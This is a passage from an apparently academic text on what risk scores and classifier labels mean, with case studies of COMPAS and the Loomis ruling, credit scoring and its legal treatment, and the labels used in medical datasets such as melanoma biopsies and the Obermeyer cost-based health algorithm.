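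The best-known legal challenge to COMPAS came from Eric Loomis. Cappelen and Dever write that Loomis "was found guilty of participating in a drive-by shooting" and received six years in prison, partly because of COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) gives a different account of the conviction. Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences, alleging that he drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any role in the shooting and pleaded guilty to only two of the less severe charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

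Under the plea agreement, the other three charges were dismissed, but the judge could consider them when choosing the sentence. The judge imposed four years for one offence and seven for the other, to run consecutively. Six of these eleven years were in prison and five were under supervision after release, so Cappelen and Dever's figure of six years matches the prison term.

Their mistake about the conviction is easy to make, because the judge found the prosecution's claim that Loomis was involved in the shooting more consistent with the facts, and treated the shooting as an aggravating factor. But no trial tested that claim against the standard of proof, and no court convicted him of the shooting. In a classifier's training data, Loomis's label for the shooting would be 1 if engineers recorded charges and 0 if they recorded convictions.

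COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report to the judge warned that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. At sentencing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community". The judge then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because his history and the risk assessment "suggest that you're extremely high risk to re-offend".

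"Extremely high" is not one of the risk labels. The judge may have added "extremely" because of Loomis's history, which included 12 arrests, rather than by misreading the chart. Either way, the remark shows how easily a rank in a norm group can become a stronger statement about one man. An expert witness for Loomis said that the court did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Without that information, the judge could not say whom Loomis was riskier than.

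Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, and could argue that other information showed his scores were inaccurate. How much this helped him depends on what "high" means. If it means he is likely to reoffend, a new job or a stable home might be evidence against it. If it means his answers place him in the top 30% of a norm group, a new job is irrelevant unless it changes one of the answers, and he would need Northpointe's weights and data to show that the ranking was wrong.

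The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to use COMPAS, but required the reports they receive to include written cautions that the method is secret, that some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing. The court added that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual, which raises the question of what we can learn about one person from a probability.

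A judge may consider a score when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, as long as the score is not the determining factor, but may not use it to decide whether the offender goes to prison. These rules are hard to apply together, because ruling out supervision in the community often means choosing prison. In Loomis's case, the court concluded that the score had received little or no weight. The sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without it.

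### Arrests, offences and the ProPublica dispute

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica, compares the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. Among defendants with no new recorded crime within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did have one, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis and argued that a given score indicated about the same chance of reoffending for both races.

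Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose a program flags 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, the police later rearrest 60% of the people it flagged and 20% of the others, so a flag means the same chance of rearrest in both groups. In the first group, 60 people are not rearrested, and the program flagged 20 of them, or 33%. In the second, 72 people are not rearrested, and it flagged 8 of them, or 11%. These rates differ because the police rearrest 40 people in the first group and 28 in the second.

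ProPublica also called the scores "remarkably unreliable" for violent crime, because only 20% of the people whom COMPAS predicted to commit violent crimes did so. That figure counts heavily against the scores if "high risk" means that a person will probably commit a violent crime, but not if it means only that the person ranks above most of a norm group. A judge who is not told about the norm group may well understand the label as ProPublica did.

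*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its cut-off dates incorrectly, which raised the two-year reoffending rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not explain why those rates differ between black and white defendants.

Both sides of the dispute relied on police and court records to decide who had reoffended. ProPublica checked which of more than 7,000 people faced new charges within two years, and reported that of those "deemed likely to re-offend", 61% were arrested. Treating an arrest as the same thing as an offence can lead to mistakes about who reoffended.

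Suppose that 30 people reoffend in each of two groups of 100. The police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in the first group and 30% in the second, perhaps because they patrol the first group's neighbourhood more often. They arrest no one else. That makes 18 arrests in the first group and 9 in the second, so a perfect predictor of arrest rates reports a risk of 18% for the first group and 9% for the second. Both figures are true if they are about arrest and false if they are about offending, since 30% of each group reoffends. A judge who reads them as rates of offending will wrongly conclude that people in the first group are twice as likely to reoffend.

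Suppose one program flags exactly the people whom the police will arrest, and another flags exactly the people who will reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 30 | 30 |
| People whom the police arrest | 18 | 9 |
| Reoffenders whom the arrest program misses | 12 of 30 (40%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| People without an arrest whom the offending program flags | 12 of 82 (15%) | 21 of 91 (23%) |

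If auditors check the arrest program against arrest records, they will find no errors in either group, even though it misses 70% of the reoffenders in the second group. If they check the offending program against the same records, they will conclude that it wrongly flags 15% of the unarrested people in the first group and 23% in the second, although everyone it flagged reoffended. Auditors using ProPublica's method could therefore find bias in a program that predicts offending perfectly and none in a program that only predicts arrests.

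*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) makes a similar point about real risk assessments. It found only modest bias when comparing predictions with arrests, but argues that this comparison wrongly assumes crimes are equally likely to lead to arrest in each group. It used national surveys to estimate how often crimes lead to arrest, and from that the number of unobserved crimes. In the invented example, the same method divides 18 arrests by 0.6 and 9 by 0.3, which gives 30 reoffenders in each group.

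The method works only if the arrest rates are accurate. Researchers often test risk assessments on violent crime because the police have less discretion over those arrests, and earlier evidence suggested that white violent offenders were at least as likely to be arrested as black ones. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for violent crime varies with the characteristics of the offence, including the offender's race. A single correction for each racial group may therefore be too crude, because the right correction also depends on the kind of crime.

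Theories of meaning differ on what "high risk" represents here. If the training labels fix its content, and those labels record arrests, a score of 9% for the second group is correct. If its content depends on what judges use it for, which is mainly to protect the public from crime, the same score is far too low. Northpointe's documents do not resolve this, because they name both arrest and crime as the outcome.

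## What does a credit score of 550 say about the person who gets it?

Companies that sell credit scores define the outcome they predict more exactly than Northpointe does. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on credit records, defines a credit score in the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* as a number or category from a statistical tool that lenders use "to predict the likelihood of certain credit behaviors, including default". It doesn't specify which behaviours or over what period, and the companies supply those details. VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* (2017) defines the outcome as falling at least 90 days behind on any obligation in the 24 months after the score. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes a similar window. Analysts calculate the predictors from a person's file on one date, then use the file from 24 months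 later to class the person as a good or bad payer.

A borrower could therefore make every mortgage payment and still count as a bad payer because of one neglected credit card. People often treat their debts differently. FICO (2026) found that among people with both a personal loan and a bank card, 11.0% fell 90 days behind on the loan between 2024 and 2026, and 21.2% on the card. A mortgage lender wants to know whether the borrower will keep up with the mortgage, but a general score predicts trouble with any debt.

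SmartCredit's scale is invented. The real FICO scale runs from 300 to 850. A score of 550 on it is "deep subprime", the lowest of the five bands in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Borrower risk profiles*. In April 2026 the average FICO score was 714, and only 10.5% of people with a score were below 550.

### From odds to points

Designers often choose a scale on which a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose a company decides that 600 stands for 30 repayers to every defaulter, and that 20 points double the odds. The odds at a score of s are then

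odds = 30 × 2^((s − 600)/20)

The odds of repayment halve with every 20-point drop in score, so they fall from 30 to 1 at 600 to about 5.3 to 1 at 550. At those odds, about 16% of people default.

| Score | Repayers per defaulter | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.94 | 52% |
| 550 | 5.3 | 16% |
| 600 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 650 | 170 | 0.6% |
| 700 | 960 | 0.1% |

Equal differences in score correspond to very different changes in risk. The chance of default is 36 percentage points higher at 500 than at 550, but half a percentage point higher at 650 than at 700.

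Converting the model's output to points adds no information. If a logistic regression predicts repayment, its weighted sum is already the natural logarithm of the odds of repayment, and the company multiplies that sum by 28.9 and adds 501.9 to get the score. A rival company might also set 600 at odds of 30 to one but use 40 points to double the odds. Its 550 would then mean odds of 12.6 to one, or a 7% chance of default, so you need to know the scale to work out the risk from a score of 550.

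If the default rate for people with Lucie's score is 16%, 84 of every 100 would not default. "Lucie will default" would therefore probably be false, though "very poor" may be a fair comparison with other borrowers.

### When the same score carries a different risk

The company sets its scale using past borrowers, and later borrowers with the same score may default more or less often. VantageScore (2022) compared people who scored between 621 and 640 in March 2009, during the financial crisis, with people who scored in the same range in March 2020. The risk of falling 90 days behind within 24 months was 55% lower in the second group. The same percentage drop would reduce the risk for the illustrative score of 550 from 16% to 7%, which is the risk at a score of 576 on the original scale.

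CFPB's *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019* describes how a general rise in scores can mislead lenders. During the pandemic, government aid and forced saving helped people pay their bills, and the average score rose by about 10 points. Lenders did not raise their requirements to match. Between 2014 and 2019, the average new cardholder had a higher score than about 50% of consumers, but only 42% by 2021. About 8% of the cards issued in 2016 had become seriously delinquent after four years, while cards issued in 2021 reached that rate in just over two. When the bureau's researchers gave the newer cards the same mix of score ranks as the older ones, almost all of the difference disappeared. A borrower's rank had remained a good guide to risk even though the score itself had not.

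More recent changes are smaller. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), the share of US credit card balances at least 30 days overdue rose from 1.9% in the third quarter of 2021 to 4.3% in the third quarter of 2024, then fell to 4.0% a year later. These figures cover borrowers with every score, so they do not show how the overdue share changed for borrowers who score 550. In FICO's 2026 report, which separates mortgage borrowers by score, serious delinquency rose by 0.1 percentage points in the two bands below 620 and did not change in the higher bands.

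Did the meaning of a score change between 2009 and 2020, or did the score become inaccurate? When asked whether the stimulus had inflated scores, an adviser at the credit bureau Equifax said that what changed was "the default rate that any given score represents". VantageScore likewise treats a score's "meaning" (its quotation marks) as implied by the observed default rates. On this view, "550" works rather like "today", which refers to a different date each day even though the rule for using it stays the same.

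This view makes scores too hard to get wrong. If 550 stands for whatever default rate people with a 550 turn out to have, it is correct on average whether 4% or 40% of them default. A bank would also have to wait 24 months after making a loan to learn what the score had meant at the time.

A score with a fixed meaning can be wrong. If 550 always means a 16% risk of default, it overstates the risk when only 7% of borrowers with that score default. But FICO denies that its score is designed to give a fixed estimate of risk, and the CFPB also says that scores rank borrowers by risk and do not predict a specific level. If a score is a rank, 550 means that Lucie is riskier than people with higher scores and less risky than people with lower ones, which can stay true through a recession.

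A bank needs more than a rank to set an interest rate, and a rank doesn't give the "likelihood" that the legal definition requires. It seems best to treat the score by itself as a rank, and "16%" as a further claim that the lender makes and has to keep up to date.

### Lucie's risk or her group's?

Lucie will either default or not, and the 16% comes from counting other people. Yet both the rank and the percentage seem to make sense only if she has a risk of her own.

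To find the probability of a single event, we first have to place it in a class of similar cases, but every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach saw this general difficulty, known as the reference-class problem. His advice, which *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* discusses, was to use the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist.

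Suppose 160 of 1,000 people with a score of 550 default (16%). Of these 1,000 people, 400 have lived at the same address for ten years, and 40 of them default (10%). In the same group, 100 people recently changed jobs, and 30 of them default (30%). Lucie has lived at her address for ten years and has just changed jobs. Only 12 people in the records share both features, and two of them defaulted. That is 17%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anything from 2% to 48%. The narrowest class contains only Lucie, and its default rate will be either 0% or 100%.

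Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses the problem to criticise a common claim about fairness, that a given score "means the same thing" for members of every racial group if scores are calibrated within each group. Hu imagines Emily, a white woman aged 20 with a risk score of 8. Among people with an 8, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people, and the rate is the same for black people, for 20-year-olds and for 35-year-olds. But it is 92.5% for men, 67.5% for women and 70% for white women aged 20. We could learn what Emily's 8 means from calibration by race only if race were the right reference class for her, and Hu finds no argument that it is.

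Checking calibration for more groups helps, but Hu points out that an imperfect system will always be miscalibrated for at least one group, the people it is wrong about. That group is contrived, since nobody can identify its members until the outcomes are known. Hu's argument is stronger for ordinary features such as sex, which a lender could check but might not have thought to.

*Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's distinction between two versions of the reference class problem. The epistemological version is how to find the correct class, and the metaphysical version is whether there is one. If there is no correct class, "Lucie's own risk is 16%" is indeterminate, and more data would not change that.

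Even if Lucie does have a risk of her own, a machine may be unable to learn it. Kim (2024) proves in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* that, under certain assumptions, a machine can learn a true probability only if it can calculate it as a frequency in a real population, and no such population exists for a risk that belongs to Lucie alone. The result also requires the pattern behind the data to stay stable, whereas default rates shift with the economy. However, Kim's standard for learning is demanding because it requires a guarantee that the machine is right, and a bank can use estimates that don't meet it.

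*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference-class problem is not really a problem, because a probability is the prediction of a particular method, and different methods can be calibrated on different sets of cases. On this view, users should choose a method that is expected to be calibrated on the sets they care about. This is good advice for a bank, which makes thousands of loans and can choose the sets that matter to its profits, but Lucie makes only one application and has no say in the choice.

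The score can still mean something true about her. She belongs to the group that this method scores at 550, and about 16% of that group default. She could dispute this by showing that the bank used the wrong records or that the group's default rate is 8%. Her firm intention to repay would not count against the claim, because many others in the group intend to repay too.

### Two good models and two scores

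Lucie's group depends on the model, and a bank could usually have built another equally accurate model. Models with about the same overall accuracy can disagree about particular people, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes it as closely related to the reference-class problem.

Chance in the training data is one source of disagreement. Suppose that 50 borrowers in a bank's records resemble Lucie, and that each had a 16% chance of default. On average eight would default, but five or eleven would not be surprising, and a model that relied on those 50 people would then estimate her risk at 10% or 22%. With 5,000 similar borrowers, chance would usually move the estimate by only about half a percentage point. Chance therefore affects estimates more for people with unusual histories, because fewer borrowers resemble them.

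George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, measured this effect on 13 million American mortgages in the records of Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. They trained a model on 22 features to predict whether a borrower would ever fall 30 days behind on payments. They then drew new labels at random from the model's predicted probabilities, as if the same borrowers had lived through the period again. They trained new models on those labels and recorded how much each person's prediction varied.

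The standard deviation was below one percentage point for 98% of the loans. The other 2% amount to some 260,000 loans, and the most unstable of them had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Borrowers who had fallen behind were more likely to be among the unstable cases. The experiment used the same features and type of model throughout, so it leaves out disagreements that come from the designers' choices.

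Evidence from other fields is mixed. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which uses medical data, cites a finding that independently trained models disagree about as often as they make mistakes. If two models that answer only "yes" or "no" are each wrong about 10% of people and disagree about 10%, then both are wrong about the same 5%, and the remaining half of each model's errors involve people whom the other model classifies correctly. The results in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) are more reassuring, since similarly accurate models agreed about prisoners much more often than they would in the worst case. When the models differ, Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of them assigns.

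A bank could copy this policy by giving each applicant the highest of several scores. That would protect Lucie from an unlucky choice of model, but it would change what the score means. If each model is calibrated, the highest of their scores will tend to understate the risk, so the bank would need to work out the default rate for each value of the new score.

American mortgage applicants may have several official credit scores. According to Glowacki and Huff (2026), in *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics*, the federal housing regulator had by May 2026 approved two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, alongside the FICO score that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had used since the late 1990s. FICO 10T predicted default best in their comparison, which FICO commissioned.

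Suppose one model gives Lucie 550 and another gives her 590, which is a risk of 4.5% on the illustrative scale. At least one score is false if both are claims about her own risk. Both can be true if each is about the group in which that model places her, but the bank still has to decide which to act on.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* observes that nobody can measure an individual's probability. But the outcomes in a large enough group can show that a model is wrong. Suppose one model predicts an average default risk of 20% for 2,000 borrowers, or 400 defaults, and another predicts 8%, or 160 defaults. If 300 of them default, both models were wrong about that group. No such test can settle a disagreement about Lucie alone.

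### The loans nobody made

Testing a model also requires outcomes, and a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The decisions that a score informs therefore also determine which outcomes anyone observes, which is called the problem of selective labels.

Suppose 1,000 people with a score of 550 apply to a bank. Branch managers interview them and approve 200, of whom 20 default, so the bank's records show a default rate of 10%. If 140 of the other 800 would also have defaulted, the rate for all 1,000 is 16%. A model that the bank trains on its own records will learn the 10% rate, which is true only of applicants the managers approved. If the bank then stops interviewing and lends to everyone with a 550, it will have 60% more defaults than it expected.

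The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the bank refuses everyone below 600 and the true risk at 550 is only 5%, the bank won't find out, because it never sees whether those applicants would have repaid. It could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants with low scores to find out, but it would have to accept the losses.

This problem is smaller for the general scores that credit bureaus sell, because those scores cover payments on any debt. If a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage, a bureau can still see whether she keeps up with her credit card payments. It has no comparable information about people with no credit at all, and FICO says it can build its model only from people whose repayment behaviour it has observed.

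If the bank refuses someone a mortgage, a prediction about that mortgage can only be about what *would* happen if she got it, which depends on its terms. Adams, Barnes and colleagues (2025) report in *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* that monthly payments on car loans rose by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023, which contributed to more missed payments. Lucie might manage mortgage payments of $1,500 a month but not $2,000. If a bank charges her more interest because of her low score, it makes her more likely to default, so "her risk of default" is incomplete until someone specifies the loan.

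### Whose file is it?

All of this assumes that the 550 is about Lucie. SmartCredit's calculation makes no real use of her name. Its input is a large collection of properties, which Cappelen and Dever call C. They consider the possibility that the output means only that *something* with all the properties in C is high risk. The bank would then assume that Lucie is that something. But if even one entry in C is wrong, she does not have all the properties in C, and perhaps nobody does.

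Cappelen and Dever prefer an account based on mental files. On this theory, people keep a file of information about each thing they think about, and the file is about whatever the information came from, even if much of it is false. Cappelen and Dever adopt Gareth Evans's version, in which the *dominant* source of the information determines what the file is about. Evans describes a young man nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Years later a stranger arrives, and the villagers take him for Turnip. At first the name "Turnip" still refers to the man who left, but as the villagers learn more about the newcomer, it gradually comes to refer to the newcomer instead.

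Cappelen and Dever state their rule for information a system receives in training. Lucie applied after SmartCredit was trained, so the rule must also cover each applicant's data. With that change, it explains how a score could be about Lucie but wrong because of errors in her file.

Such errors can come from another person's records. In 2013, Julie Miller of Oregon won a case against Equifax because the bureau had mixed her records with another Julie Miller's and failed to correct them despite her complaints.

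Suppose Lucie's file lists 20 accounts. Seventeen are hers and in good order, and three unpaid ones belong to a stranger with the same name. Without those three, she would score 690. Lucie is the dominant source by number of accounts, but the stranger is by influence on the score, since her debts account for the whole drop of 140 points. Evans did not think dominance was just a matter of quantity, and Cappelen and Dever add that it depends on what interpreters care about. The bank cares about its applicant, which favours the natural verdict that the 550 is about Lucie and misrepresents her.

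The rule gives a stranger result if *everything* in the file belongs to the other woman. All the information then comes from her, so the score is about her and may be correct. Cappelen and Dever's functional account of predication suggests instead that the score is about Lucie, because she is the person the bank will refuse. A similar choice arises when a hospital swaps two blood samples. We could say that the laboratory's result is true of the person who gave the blood and that the hospital has applied it to the wrong patient, or we could say that the patient's report is false. Lucie can complain under either description, but under the first her complaint is against whoever matched the file to her, and under the second it is that the score is wrong.

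If a couple has joint accounts, each partner's credit score could reflect how the household pays its bills, even though each receives a separate number. Cappelen and Dever imagine a similar case, in which an AI detective receives data about a crime family and its verdict might concern the family or its individual members.

### What the law makes of a score

American law separates the score from the lending decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that uses a score for a home loan to give the applicant a notice, and it sets the notice's wording. The notice describes the score as a "computer generated summary" and states that the credit bureau "plays no part in the decision" and cannot give specific reasons for it.

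The bureau does have to explain the score itself if a consumer asks for it. It must disclose the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered this one, in order of their effect, with the number of recent credit enquiries as a possible fifth. These factors depend on the model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Two bureaus could therefore give Lucie the same 550 for different reasons.

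The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant to the specific reasons for a refusal. Under the regulation that implements the act, failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient explanation, so the lender can't just tell Lucie that her score was 550. It might be enough to tell her that she made several late card payments, if those were a principal reason for the refusal.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the EU's data protection law if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case involved SCHUFA, a German company that calculates the probability that people will meet their payment commitments. A lender had refused someone credit after receiving a SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court reasoned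 that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, people could lose their protection, because the lender would have no explanation to give and the scoring company would have no duty to give one.

The ruling concerns what a scoring company does to someone by issuing a score, and it makes the company answerable for that act as well as for the data behind the score. It does not require the score to mean something different in Europe, so a probability of 16% may still represent the same thing in Frankfurt and in Chicago.

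An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In a second ruling, in February 2025, the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

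The diagram and the calculation that Lucie's bank showed her would fail this test. But the court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The bank could run Lucie's application again without the late card payments and tell her, for example, that she would have scored 610. It could do this without knowing what the 13,483 in the middle of the calculation stands for.

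## What does a medical classifier's "malignant" or "high risk" track?

The labels "malignant" and "pneumonia" in medical training data usually record someone's judgment, sometimes as interpreted by software. A bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid a loan, but hospitals often have no comparable event to record.

### Where medical labels come from

For skin cancer, the label usually comes from a biopsy. A doctor cuts out a suspicious mole, and a pathologist examines a thin slice of it under a microscope. Researchers who don't want to rely on one pathologist can ask a panel and use the majority view.

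Labels for chest X-rays often come from radiologists' reports. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from three American hospital systems. Those from Mount Sinai Hospital had no labels, so the team labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program to label the rest. The program counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Hernias were too rare for this method, so the team counted every report containing the word "hernia" as positive, which would include a report of "no hernia".

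The other two hospital systems labelled pneumonia less liberally, so the same label recorded slightly different things in different places. None of the labels recorded a full diagnosis either, because, as Zech and colleagues point out, diagnosing pneumonia requires both signs on an X-ray and suitable symptoms.

Laboratory tests can supply labels too. If a positive COVID-19 test determines the label, the label is about infection, even if the patient's lungs look normal. Labels can also come from insurance records, which contain codes for diagnoses and treatments, along with their costs. Other labels record later events. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, for example, examines systems that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Readmission is easy to record, but a patient may return because nobody at home could help, while a sicker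 patient may stay away.

### When pathologists disagree

For *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017), Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues sent slides from 240 skin biopsies to 187 pathologists in ten US states. Each pathologist read 48 slides, and 118 of them read the same slides again at least eight months later. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes and compared them with the consensus of three experienced specialists.

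| Class | Example | Readings that matched the specialists | Readings the same pathologist repeated later |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ordinary mole | 92% | 77% |
| II | moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% |
| III | melanoma in situ (confined to the outer skin) | 40% | 60% |
| IV | early invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| V | more advanced invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

Thirty-six pathologists gave one slide 18 different diagnostic terms. The study deliberately included many difficult cases, whereas most biopsies in practice are of ordinary moles. Elmore and colleagues estimate that the specialists would confirm about 83% of diagnoses for the usual mix of biopsies.

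Experts also disagree with each other. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues asked eight expert pathologists to diagnose 792 suspicious growths from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. The panel labelled 73 growths melanoma in situ but was unanimous on only ten of them. The panel's label differed from the local pathologist's in 14.9% of all cases.

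A classifier trained on such a panel's majority view may output a probability higher than the share of pathologists who would make the diagnosis. Suppose that 80% of all pathologists would call a mole melanoma and 20% would call it benign. If researchers pick eight pathologists at random, the chance that at least five of them say "melanoma" is about 94%. For moles like this one, a well-trained classifier would output about 0.94 if its labels were panel majorities, and 0.80 if each label came from one randomly chosen pathologist. Neither number is the probability that the mole is melanoma, because most pathologists could be wrong about it.

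When the pathologists on the panel say "melanoma", they presumably mean something about the mole, not just that most of the panel would call it melanoma. A pathologist outvoted seven to one can still argue that the others are wrong about the mole. If the labellers' intentions help to fix the content of the classifier's output, as with Pat's loan records, then the output is also about the mole, and it can be false even when the whole panel agrees.

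This answer is less convincing for the 72 growths on which no five experts agreed. The most experienced pathologist alone decided those labels, including 37 of the 199 "invasive melanoma" labels, and diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel. A different expert in that role would probably have produced different training data, and so a classifier that labeled different growths as invasive melanoma.

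### How a tumour looks and what it will do

Pathologists judge how cells look, which doesn't always predict what the cells will do, and that is what patients want to know. In overdiagnosis, doctors correctly identify an abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. Unlike an ordinary mistake, this can occur even when every pathologist agrees about the slide.

Suppose a classifier outputs "malignant" for 100 growths that all pathologists would call melanoma in situ, and 20 of them would spread if untreated. The classifier has made no errors if "malignant" means that the cells look a certain way, but 80 if it means that the growth would spread. The word might also mean that the growth belongs to a type that spreads often enough to justify removing it, which could be true of all 100, including the 80 that would not spread.

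It is unclear which of these meanings the labels have. The scheme that Elmore and colleagues used defines each class by its *perceived* risk of progression and attaches a suggested treatment. For example, melanoma in situ is in a "higher risk" class, and the suggested treatment is to cut out at least 5 mm of surrounding skin. The label therefore includes a forecast, though the pathologist bases it on appearance. Elmore and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously established how well the criteria predict what happens to patients.

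Treatment makes the forecast hard to check. Once a surgeon has removed a growth, nobody can observe whether it would have spread, just as a bank cannot observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers could follow patients who decline surgery, but their growths may be less worrying than those of patients who accept it.

Perhaps "melanoma" works like "gold" in Kripke's account and names a biological kind to which most of the labelled samples belong. A molecular test might one day identify this kind and show that pathologists were wrong about some slides even when they all agreed. But there may be no such kind. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* describes these growths as lying largely on a spectrum from benign to malignant, and Elmore and colleagues note that there is no biological reference standard. If the biology is continuous, the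 boundary between "benign" and "malignant" is partly a decision about when to treat.

Doctors can also change such a boundary. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* reviews evidence about ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts of the breast. If doctors stopped calling the low-risk form cancer, a classifier trained on older records would still output "cancer" for it. The cells and their risk would be the same, but doctors would now count the output as an error. They would also have to agree on which cases are low-risk, but in most of the grading studies in the review, agreement was below 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

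If a patient with a harmless growth is told it is "malignant" and takes that to mean "this will spread if we leave it", the patient has a false belief, even if the pathologist and the classifier both correctly described how the cells look. A hospital can avoid this by reporting the cells' appearance and the estimated risk separately.

### A score trained on cost and read as need

Nobody disagreed about the numbers in the best-known case of a misleading medical label, which involved software that American health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the scores that one widely used program gave to patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

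The algorithm used a year of insurance records, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its training label was each patient's total medical costs in the following year. For its care programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients above the threshold from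 17.7% to 46.5%.

The score predicted cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The difference in health arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and patients who distrust doctors may seek less care. A system that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

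To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Training label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
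|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy might miss this effect, because each model predicted the other outcomes reasonably well.

Doctors corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

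A high score could represent high future costs or high health needs. Suppose Grace and Helen have the same score, and each one's care will cost $30,000 next year. Grace has five chronic conditions and often cannot get to appointments, while Helen has three and sees her specialists regularly. Ranking them equally is correct if the score represents cost, but ranks Grace too low if it represents need. The program was trained to predict cost, which supports the first reading, but Obermeyer and colleagues describe its stated goal as predicting complex health needs, which is also what the hospital wanted to know.

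The score's purpose doesn't fully settle what it tracks, because the programmes exist partly to save money. But they do this mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. Avoidable cost and health need both fit that purpose better than total cost does. The number of chronic conditions is only a proxy for need, and it could still underestimate the needs of people with poor access to care, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have an undiagnosed illness.

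The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a later version.

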